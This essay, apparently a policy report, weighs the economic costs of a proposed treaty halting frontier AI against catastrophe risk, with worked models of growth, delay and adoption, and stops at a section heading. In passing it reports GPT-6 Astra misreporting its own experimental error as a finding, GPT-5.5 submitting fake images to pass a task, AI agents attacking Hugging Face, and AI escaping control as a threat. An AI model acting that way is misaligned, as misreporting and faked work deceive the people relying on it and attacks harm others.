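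The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. An exception could permit a supervised training run above the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. For a medium-sized run, an exception could make approval the default, so the technical body would need a reason to refuse. The Director-General would judge which activities were safe, but either the United States or China could overrule the decision.

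### A hospital, a bank and a software company

Suppose a hospital wants a model that finds tumors in scans. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on the equivalent of 100 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring begins. Eight H100s could do the training in about two days, and the hospital could own that many without registering them.

A project a hundred times larger would need approval, and inspectors could examine its training data, including patients' records. The draft would require the inspectors' access to be logged and forbid them to take data away, but privacy law might still stop a hospital from showing the records to foreign officials. A medical exception would make approval more likely but might not remove the inspection.

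The hospital might instead adapt an existing general-purpose model. The draft counts this as post-training, for which the limit is lower, at 10²³ FLOP, and its clause on exceptions doesn't mention that limit. This omission would seldom matter. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of medical text takes only about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the hospital wouldn't even have to report it.

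A bank that rents an existing model to read loan applications would need no permission, because the company running the model would deal with the inspectors. The bank would notice the treaty mainly when the model went out of date. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train it on about 170 billion new tokens, which could cover a great deal of new law and financial news. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the update. The bank could avoid the need for approval by supplying new documents with each question, which involves no training.

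The bank would have more trouble if it ran the model itself, because a large enough cluster would be subject to registration and inspection. Inspectors could have the chips switched off, so a bank that relied on AI to process payments would need a backup.

The treaty would affect a software company much more if it wanted to train a coding agent better than any on sale. The company could train a new general-purpose model only below the main limit, or improve an existing one only within the lower limit for post-training. If its engineers invented a much better training technique, they would probably be doing restricted research, even if their experiments were small.

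The company could still improve the scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools, check its work and try again. It is unclear whether it could do so freely. The draft's definition of methods for creating frontier models leaves out those that don't change a model's parameters, such as better prompts. But Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that research restrictions need to cover better algorithms for inference, which could include some scaffolding. Negotiators would have to settle this, because better scaffolding can make an old model much more useful and also more dangerous.

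### One model for all three

A hospital, a bank and a software company may all want the same model. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for filling in online forms, updating customer records, analyzing scientific data and testing software. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 as a model for software engineering, office work and scientific research. A ban on training stronger coding agents would therefore probably deny banks a better assistant too. A model kept in service for banks could also help someone do forbidden AI research.

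Companies already try to allow some uses and block others by controlling who has access. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions, according to TechSpot. Fable 5.1 is widely available and blocks some risky work in cybersecurity and science. Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions, but only approved organizations can use it. A treaty could require similar controls, so that a vaccine laboratory could use abilities that an anonymous customer couldn't. These controls wouldn't work for models people have already downloaded, because users can remove the safeguards.

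Another problem is that existing models may already be too dangerous to leave in use. When a conference published the MIRI agreement in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still promised to preserve "access to current, safe AI applications". A month earlier, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Anthropic had made public a class of model that it had first considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic had since added safeguards, so the release doesn't show that either decision was wrong. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face that July ran on models that OpenAI had already trained, and a treaty that allowed every existing model would allow those too.

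Negotiators could approve existing models one at a time instead. That would be safer, but customers of a rejected model would lose it at short notice, and companies would have a reason to rush new models into use before the treaty took effect.

### Tool AI

A different approach is to regulate what kind of system a developer builds, as well as how much computation it takes. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that people should build "tool AI" instead of AGI. He defines AGI by its autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing the tasks well). He considers a system that is strong in all three too dangerous to build until developers can guarantee that it is secure. The essay's website presents other kinds of AI as a source of tremendous benefit that people should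 keep building and using.

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly capable but does only one job and runs only when a person uses it. A self-driving car drives autonomously and well but can't do anything else. Aguirre's approach also sorts the three earlier cases sensibly. The hospital's model is narrow, and the bank's assistant is general but can work under close supervision. A coding agent that works alone for days on any software problem comes much closer to having all three properties.

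Aguirre would also cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed of a running system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the combined speed of 100,000 H100 chips. His training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's and would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. The safety of his plan therefore depends much more on the limits on autonomy, which he would support with regulation and strict legal liability for developers.

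Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to regulate, because someone can add it after training. A short program can prompt a model for the next step, carry it out, feed the result back and repeat. Such a program would turn the bank's assistant into an agent without changing its parameters. A regulator could require human approval for important actions, but would have to check millions of users rather than a few developers.

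Customers also have good reason to want autonomous AI. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would beat tools in the market because people are slow and expensive supervisors. Current products support his argument. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of using a computer, in simulations where each task took roughly 40 minutes. If an employee had to watch the whole time, the employer would lose much of the saving.

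A tool is not necessarily safe, either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a powerful enough search for solutions may find one that works in a way nobody intended. A person who trusts the tool could then carry out a harmful plan that it produced. Researchers could also use excellent tools to build the AGI that Aguirre wants to prevent.

These objections are strong against relying on tool AI alone, but weaker against using the idea to decide which projects should be exempt from a limit on training. Exempting a large protein model is much safer than exempting a large model that can write software, browse the web and work unattended, and an inspector can usually tell the two apart by their training data.

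### Is there value left in existing models?

The cost of a halt depends heavily on why AI hasn't already changed the economy more. If companies have been slow to adopt good models, they could go on benefiting from them for years after a halt. But if the models still aren't good enough for most jobs, a halt would keep them from improving enough to do those jobs.

Adoption figures suggest that firms have plenty of room to use AI more. In August 2025 about 10 percent of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, up from about 4 percent two years earlier. The share has probably risen since. But the survey counts a firm that uses AI for one minor task the same as a firm that has reorganized its whole business around it. It also doesn't show whether the other firms were slow to adopt AI or had sensibly decided that it wouldn't help them.

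Price is another reason not to use the best models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that for many tasks Claude Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price. The French trade publication LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) found the model impressive only in its high-effort mode, which is expensive. A halt on more capable models would make little difference in work where no one will pay for the best model already available. But the MIRI draft would also restrict research on more efficient chips and algorithms, so the price of AI would fall more slowly. For many small firms, this could be a greater loss than never getting a more capable model.

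Software shows how much can go wrong between a useful model and a useful product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. With increases of that size, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

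Companies could probably get more value from today's models by getting better at reviewing code, deciding what to build and finding customers. But the extra code may have been worth little, or companies may need more capable models to test and finish it. The study shows that a rise in activity is a poor measure of economic benefit, but it doesn't show how much benefit would appear if companies had longer to adapt.

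Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including planning research and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models met 65 percent of these standards in October, but that staff would have rejected or revised their work on every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

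A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's standard at analyzing a data center.

Epoch's results suggest that quality, as well as slow adoption, is holding AI back. They come from one small research group whose work requires a lot of judgment, so they provide little evidence about tasks like invoicing or customer service. The test also somewhat understates AI's usefulness, because Epoch dropped a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates its chart-making, which suggests that at least some organizations adopt AI quickly once it is good enough. If most employers did the same, a halt would cost more than the low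 adoption figures imply.

### What a freeze in 2025 would have lost

The Remote Labor Index shows more clearly what one more year of development can add. It tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as architecture, video, data analysis and web apps. Human judges compare each result with a professional's work and decide whether a client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

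The projects are worth $144,000 in total, as The Decoder reported, or $600 each on average. The table uses this average to estimate the value of the acceptable work per 100 projects.

| Date | Best result for | Success rate | Acceptable work per 100 projects |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | $1,500 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $3,780 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $4,980 |
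| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $9,480 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | about $12,600 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $24,780 |

A freeze in October 2025 would have left the index near 2.5 percent if nothing else had improved, about 94 percent below the success rate reached 13 months later. But some of the gain came from scaffolding and larger budgets, which a ban on training would have allowed. In the mid-2026 tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent poor work back for correction, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Running the best 2025 model with the same scaffolding and budget would show how much of the rise came from better models.

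The financial loss from such a freeze would have been smaller than the success rates suggest. 新智元 reports that the tests allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. At that price, trying 100 projects could cost $15,000 and yield acceptable work worth $9,480, so a client would have done better to hire people from the start. The attempts pay for themselves only when the success rate is above

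150 ÷ 600 = 25 percent.

If Fable 5.2 costs the same, 100 attempts yield $24,780 of work for $15,000. A client who tries it on every project saves an average of about $98 a project, or 16 percent of the usual price. A client who knew in advance which projects would succeed could save 31 percent by sending only those. But someone has to check the results, and if each check costs $50, the client who tries every project saves only 8 percent.

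Checking AI work is difficult to automate. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges, the judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself.

The index covers remote freelance projects that can be specified in advance, so its percentages are not estimates for nursing, farming or most office jobs. It does show that the benefit of progress can arrive suddenly. On these assumptions, a freeze in the summer of 2026 would have halted progress just before the best model became worth using for such work. A freeze in December might do the same for another occupation, and no one could predict which one.

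The index also can't measure discoveries that only a more capable general-purpose model could make. The MIRI draft would allow narrow models in medicine and science, but a halt would still mean going without some treatments and inventions. How long a halt is worth that loss depends on the risk of catastrophe as well as the pace of growth.

### Losses to chipmakers and investors

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Those costs have grown quickly since they wrote it. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in November 2026. About 93 percent of it came from data centers, and net income was $65.3 billion.

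Chip sales would continue under the MIRI draft, but its Executive Council could limit them to replacing old chips and "modest expansion" for approved uses. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year. Suppose chips last four years. In units of the latest year's sales, the chips in use then amount to

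1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 ≈ 1.62.

Replacing the chips over four years would take an average of about 41 percent of the latest year's production each year. If Nvidia's data center revenue fell in proportion, it would drop from about $430 billion a year to $175 billion. The drop would be much larger in the first year, because the chips old enough to replace would equal only about 6 percent of a year's production. A council that wanted to avoid a collapse could allow more chips for inference, but each extra chip would add to the computing power available to a state that later broke the treaty.

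Investors in AI developers would lose money too. Anthropic went public on November 19 and closed the day worth about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By December 4 its shares were about 45 percent above the offer price, which implies a value of roughly $2.2 trillion. If a halt cut that value in half, shareholders would lose about $1.1 trillion on paper.

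A fall in share prices isn't the same as a loss to the economy. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, including profits from systems the treaty is meant to prevent. Some of the expected profits would have come at the expense of other companies. But share prices leave out most of what customers would have gained from better and cheaper AI. The figures are therefore more useful for judging who would oppose a treaty than whether it would make the world poorer.

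Some losses would reach people who never chose to invest in AI. Pension funds own shares in chipmakers, and towns have planned power lines and tax revenue around data centers. A sudden halt could also leave companies unable to repay loans for buildings they no longer needed. Governments could reduce these losses by limiting growth in stages and letting owners convert data centers from training to inference, but that would take longer and leave more chips in use.

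Chip owners might also demand compensation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and Scher and colleagues mention such takings as one way to bring chips into monitored buildings. A rule that only limits how owners use their chips often requires no payment, though companies would probably challenge it in court.

Compensating researchers would be much cheaper. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work. Scher and colleagues suggest it as a precedent for AI researchers who lose their jobs. Paying each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies $1 million a year would cost $5 billion a year, about as much as Nvidia takes in every four days. The payments would also give people who know how to build frontier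 models less reason to work for a state outside the treaty.

### Access for poorer countries

Countries without large AI companies have less to lose from a fall in share prices, but they could lose their chance to catch up. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution that called for helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. A treaty that froze the current distribution of chips would conflict with that aim unless it also gave those countries something in return.

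The MIRI draft mainly offers permission to buy AI chips and run large clusters under supervision, much like the bargain over nuclear power in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But that permission is worth little to a government that can't afford the chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a cluster of 1,000 would have cost around $31 million, not counting the building and electricity.

The draft also gives poorer countries less reason to join than it may seem, because outsiders could still rent chips in member countries over the internet and run existing models on them. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this access if necessary. That would make membership more valuable, but would also take useful AI away from hospitals and schools in countries that had done nothing dangerous.

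Supporters of benefit sharing would offer more. Cullen O'Keefe proposed in *Chips for Peace* (2024) that a group of leading states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries and keep dangerous capabilities from outsiders. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity. At 2025 prices, the entire fund would buy about 96,000 H100 chips, leaving nothing for power or staff. The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent because its richer members pay for poorer ones to replace the chemicals it restricts.

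Governments could share money, chips or access to models. Chips give a country the most independence, but they create more sites to inspect and more hardware that a future government could misuse. Access to models in monitored data centers is cheaper and safer, though the supplier can withdraw it. In 2026, Anthropic suspended and later restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and 新智元 attributes an interruption in the Center for AI Safety's tests of Fable 5 to US export controls. A health ministry would reasonably hesitate to rely on a service that a foreign government could interrupt.

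Open-weight models avoid some of that dependence, and the draft would let countries adapt them. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of text in a local language takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. 16 H100s could do this in about 18 hours, and no inspector would need to approve it. A treaty fund could pay for this training, for local data collection and for shared computers in regions that have few. It could also guarantee members a minimum level of access that no single supplier could cut off, which would be a stronger reason to join than permission to buy chips.

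## Weighing economic growth against catastrophe

Whether a halt to AI development is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes people as well as on its cost, so even a halt that cost investors a trillion dollars could be justified if it prevented a catastrophe. Economists and philosophers have built models to compare the gains from AI with the danger. Their conclusions range from stopping at once to accepting a risk of extinction above 90 percent, mostly because they make different assumptions about the value of money, long life and future generations.

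### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Jones made up the 1 percent for illustration. The 10 percent is a generous assumption, since American growth has averaged about 2 percent a year for 150 years.

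In this model, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*,

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 each a year, and economists typically value a year of life at around $250,000, so *v* is about 6. A 1 percent risk then costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption and brings 10 percent growth, so people should go ahead. A 2 percent risk would cost 12 percent, and they should stop at once.

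If the risk is 1 percent, people should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones uses a standard utility function, which turns consumption *c* into well-being *u*:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ ÷ (1 − *γ*).

The constant *ū* makes life better than death, and *γ* (gamma) sets how fast the value of consumption falls. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when *γ* is 1, and a quarter as much when *γ* is 2. (When *γ* is exactly 1, a logarithm replaces the fraction.)

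If *γ* is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a total extinction risk of about 33 percent. If *γ* is 2, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. This value reaches 10 when *c* is about 1.57, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent risk. As people become richer, they gain less from extra consumption and would lose more by dying.

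Jones also considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone immediately or brings lasting benefits. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2, unlimited consumption justifies an extinction risk of at most 7 percent, because well-being cannot exceed *ū*. When *γ* is 1 or less, well-being has no ceiling, and any risk short of certainty would be worth taking for unlimited consumption. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, which is a good reason to prefer the more cautious rows.

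### Longer lives

In the last column of the table, Jones assumes that medical advances from AI cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With *γ* at 2, this raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 percent to 29 percent. People accept more risk because they are trading one chance of dying for another, and extra years of life in the model don't lose value as they add up, as extra cars would.

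This calculation treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction would be much worse, because it would also prevent later generations from ever living. Jones acknowledges that this view could justify more caution.

The calculation also assumes that people can't have the longer lives without the dangerous AI. Suppose narrow medical models, which the MIRI draft would allow, could halve the death rate by themselves. Jones's formula then gives an acceptable risk of about 4 percent for adding the dangerous AI, instead of 29 percent. If safer AI also raised ordinary growth from 2 percent to 4 percent, the acceptable risk would fall to about 2 percent. The economic case for ASI therefore depends heavily on what it could do that other AI couldn't, and nobody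 knows whether, for example, curing aging would require it.

### Deaths during a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a much bolder argument from medicine. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

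People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, would lengthen the average life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If it extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

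Few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, as Bostrom points out, so simply adding up years may overstate how much risk they want. But even a fairly cautious person could accept a large risk for the chance to live 1,400 years. Someone who valued a life by the square root of its length would refuse the coin flip but accept an 83 percent risk of death for that chance.

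Bostrom's work on timing is more useful for judging a treaty, because a government can usually wait instead of choosing between now and never. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In the basic version of the model, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it halves each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If it doesn't fall at all, there is no reason to wait. Valuing each future year 3 percent less than the one before lengthens the eight months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries then count for less.

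These short delays depend partly on a simplification. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 percent a year. But about 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, a rate of 0.76 percent, because most people have decades before they are likely to die. Using that rate in the formula lengthens the best delay in the first example from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat shorter, because people would age while they waited, but still years rather than months.

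Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have an AGI they can study. He therefore suggests reaching that point quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using the AGI widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Scher and colleagues would stop before anyone trained such a system. They and Bostrom differ because they hold different views on whether people could study an AGI without a worse version of the attack on Hugging Face.

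Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. For example, work might move to secret or military projects, or a short pause might turn into a permanent ban. He sees more promise in a limited agreement in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centers were idle.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the support for acceleration in Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper considers only people now alive, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. Replying to a critic in the paper's online discussion, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this view was correct, only that it might be part of a better one.

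### What a year's delay must achieve

A simpler calculation makes it easier to see how future people change the answer. Let *k* be the share of the future's value that a year's delay costs, *p* the chance of losing everything if people go ahead now, and *d* the amount by which the delay lowers that chance. Waiting is better if

(1 − *k*)(1 − *p* + *d*) > 1 − *p*,

which means that

*d* > *k*(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *k*).

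If the delay costs 1 percent and the risk is 10 percent, *d* must be more than 0.91 percentage points, so the year of delay has to reduce the risk to less than about 9.1 percent.

| Value lost in a year's delay | Fall in risk needed, starting from 10% | An assumption that could give this cost |
|---:|---:|---|
| 5% | 4.7 points | A government discounts future benefits by 5% a year |
| 2.5% | 2.3 points | Only people now alive count, and they die at Bostrom's rate |
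| 1% | 0.91 points | The example above |
| 0.1% | 0.09 points | Future people have 90% of the value and lose nothing by waiting |
| 0.01% | 0.009 points | Future people have 99% of the value and lose nothing by waiting |

The last two rows still assume that the delay loses 1 percent of the value for people now alive. If 99 percent of all value belongs to people who will live later, the delay loses only 1 percent of the remaining 1 percent. The delay is then worthwhile if it prevents catastrophe in just one of 11,000 cases. Bostrom similarly showed in 2003 that even very long delays could in theory be best for humanity if they made its survival more likely.

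If a halt loses 1 percent of the future's value each year, a ten-year halt would lose almost 10 percent, and would have to remove nearly all of a 10 percent risk to be worthwhile. After about ten and a half years, it would lose more than it could save. With a 25 percent risk, the limit would be about 29 years. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades, which is hard to justify on these numbers unless the risk is high, the yearly loss is low or future generations count for a great deal.

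Concern for future generations doesn't always favor caution, though. In Jones's case of unlimited consumption, with *γ* at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 percent to 3 percent if AI does nothing for health. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91 percent, because every later generation would gain too. But Jones compares AI now with no AI ever. If people could build it safely 20 years later, nearly all those generations would still live longer. Caring about the future is therefore a much better argument for delay than for a permanent ban.

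### Could growth shorten a dangerous period?

Waiting could also be dangerous, because a nuclear war or an engineered disease could destroy civilization during a halt, and a safe superintelligence might have prevented it. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress can make humanity safer by getting it through a dangerous period sooner.

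Suppose a stage of technology lasts 50 years and carries a 0.2 percent yearly risk of extinction. The total risk is then about 9.5 percent. If people get through the stage in 25 years, the total falls to 4.9 percent. If they stop halfway and stay there, catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. Growth could also reduce risk because richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more reason to spend money on safety. In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that the growth rate with the least risk is usually above zero and may well be high.

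The argument is weaker when developing the technology is the danger. If developing it twice as fast doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays about the same. If it quadruples the yearly risk, the total risk in the example rises to about 18 percent. An uncontrolled ASI seems closer to this case, since the danger would come from building it and a rushed developer might take less care.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that technologies advance together and that governments respond sensibly to the risks. They say their paper is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. They also acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism that people have mostly asserted that humanity is in a temporary period of danger without defending the claim well. Their work is a strong reason not to freeze the whole economy, but a much weaker reason to oppose a ban on ASI that lets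 vaccines, clean energy and existing AI keep improving. The MIRI draft falls between these two policies, because its limits on chips and general-purpose research would slow progress in other fields too.

### Waiting to learn

Delay can also be worthwhile because people know more afterward. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open the option value of waiting. Suppose a new AI system has an 80 percent chance of being harmless and worth 100, and a 20 percent chance of doing permanent damage worth −300. Launching it now is worth

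0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

If a year of study would reveal whether the system was harmful but reduce its benefits to 95, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 95 = 76. But if people could withdraw a harmful system after losing only 10, launching it now would be worth 78, slightly more than waiting. If they could neither withdraw it nor learn anything in the year, waiting would lower the value from 20 to 16.

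In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but might turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. If they initially put the chance of a disaster at 20 percent, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, their estimate falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40. The sectors with the least potential for harm should therefore switch first, and others should follow as confidence grows.

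In the paper's numerical example, half the sectors that switch to the new technology can't go back after a disaster, and the harm is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The best plan takes about 40 years to bring the new technology into every sector if it improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

There are two reasons to adopt a better technology more slowly, though doing so seems odd. A more powerful technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful. Also, when growth is fast, most of the benefit comes far in the future, so losing a few early years matters less. But when the possible harm is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement favors faster adoption.

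Unregulated companies would switch to AI too soon, because they don't pay for all the harm they cause. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-made disinformation that damages democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or temporary bans in the sectors with the greatest potential harm. Such rules can discourage useful work. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability law.

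The long timetable depends on people learning about the dangers equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity and accept that people might learn more from early use, which would favor trials in a few sectors. A bank can learn a lot from letting AI handle some loan applications, and it can usually go back to human staff. The case for waiting is stronger with ASI because nobody could withdraw a system that had escaped control. But years without a disaster before anyone had built ASI would be little evidence that it was safe, so the waiting period would have to include research that could reveal the danger.

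### Whether waiting brings safety, and who takes the risk

Jones leaves safety research out of the calculation, and Bostrom assumes a rate of progress. Nobody has measured the real rate. A treaty could raise it by giving researchers more time and money, or lower it by denying them access to the advanced systems they need to study. If a country outside the treaty kept building more capable AI, even good research might not reduce the danger much. Someone who expects little progress on safety can therefore consistently think that ASI is dangerous and that a short pause is useless. A halt until researchers succeed could still make sense if the risk is high enough.

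The results can also change with small technical choices. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to cover pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had affected the results on pauses, and that with the error corrected, pauses were worthwhile in some cases. A government would be unwise to base the length of a halt on any one of these models.

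People also differ in how much they stand to gain or lose from speed. Jones finds that poorer people should accept more danger for higher living standards, and Bostrom adds that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry. A healthy child and an 80-year-old with cancer might reasonably want opposite policies. Risk could also fall on people who get none of the benefits. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more. But a country that expected no benefit from ASI should accept no added risk, however much the rest of the world stood to gain. It would have good reason to demand a share of the benefits, or a vote on whether anyone may take the risk.

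## Caution while AI spreads through the economy

AI systems that read loan applications or hospital scans could not cause the kind of catastrophe that a treaty on superintelligent AI is meant to prevent. But their spread affects how soon more dangerous systems arrive, how hard those systems would be to stop, and how well prepared people would be.

### Customers, chips and the next model

Customers help pay for the next generation of models. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 percent more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). More than half came from businesses. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the company's operating loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Together, the revenue and loss imply costs of about $20.9 billion.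 Customers covered 48 percent of that, up from 40 percent in the previous quarter. The loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

Investors cover the gap because they expect many more customers later. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so selling 1 percent of the company would bring in $12.5 billion, more than it lost in the quarter. Adoption therefore helps fund training through current sales and through investors' expectations of future sales. These figures don't separate OpenAI's spending on training from its spending on serving customers. Google and Meta can also pay for training with advertising revenue, and a government can pay with taxes, so slower adoption would restrain them less than it would restrain OpenAI or Anthropic.

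A halt on training wouldn't necessarily ruin these companies, because it would also save them the cost of building new models.

In the short run, customers and researchers compete for chips. Anthropic expected so much demand for Fable 5 in June that it planned to drop the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks, until it had enough capacity. Over several years, though, revenue pays for more chips, and a company can switch them to training. Suppose it has 700,000 H100-equivalents serving customers and diverts a tenth of them. At 40 percent efficiency, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in

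10²⁶ ÷ (70,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 41 days. Customers might notice only that answers had become slower. A treaty that encouraged wide use would have to keep watching the chips that made it possible.

Dependence on AI also makes a later halt more disruptive. When a US government order took Fable 5 offline in June, ServeTheHome asked what would happen to a business that trusted only one model to do a task accurately. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few customers could have reorganized their work around it. Withdrawing a model after a year of use would do more damage, and officials who knew this might hesitate even when the danger was real.

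### What people learn from use

Wide use also benefits safety because it reveals faults that developers miss and funds work on defense. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups through *Project Glasswing*, a program to secure important software. Anthropic says its model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Fixing them also protects people against attackers who use other companies' models.

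Officials gain experience when they examine real products. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the US testing center, evaluate early versions of their models. But others can learn from this work only if the government publishes what it does. In September a group of advocates asked President Trump to release the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

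### Restraint, delay or resilience

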